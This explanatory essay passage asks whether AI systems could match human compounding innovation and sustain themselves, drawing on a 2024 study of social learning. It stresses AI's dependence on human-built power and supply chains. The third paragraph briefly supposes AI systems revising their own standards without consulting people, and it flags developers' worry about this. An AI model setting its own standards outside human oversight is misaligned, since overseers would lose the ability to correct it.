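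A verifier is also not enough to keep discovery going. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) examine how machines could match what they call compounding innovation, in which each new idea creates openings for others. A system that learns by trial and error in a small, unchanging world eventually repeats the same actions and stops producing anything new to learn from. Competition helps because each improvement by one player gives the others a new problem to solve, much as faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players converge on a small set of strategies. Imitation can also hold back discovery, because if inventing takes a lot of effort and copying takes little, copiers do better than inventors until there is little new to copy.

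Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think richer forms of social life could overcome these limits. They point to competition for scarce resources, lasting relationships between individuals, and groups that act as units, as the cells of a body do. In 2024 they judged that existing multi-agent systems still failed to produce innovations that build on one another. AI's mathematical work in 2026 shows that it can add important results to human knowledge, but people had posed the problems and built on some of the answers. To match a human community, AI systems would have to draw new questions from their own answers over many rounds and collect new facts about the world themselves.

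Human communities revise their standards as well as their knowledge. Doctors once judged treatments largely by experience and authority, but later expected controlled trials. A community of AI systems would likewise have to notice when one of its tests rewarded the wrong thing, and agree on a better one without asking a person. Developers have good reason to be wary, because the systems might adopt standards that people would reject.

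Even then, the community would need electricity to keep running, and people build the power stations, mine the metals, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. Someone who lives in a city could not do all of this either, but a human community includes people who can, and it trains their successors. AI systems would need machines that could run the entire supply chain, including factories that make more such machines. This material dependence is the plainest reason to deny that present AI maintains itself, but it has little to do with having learned from people. A system that had learned everything from its own experiments would need just as much electricity, and one that ran its own power stations would still have learned its physics from human books.
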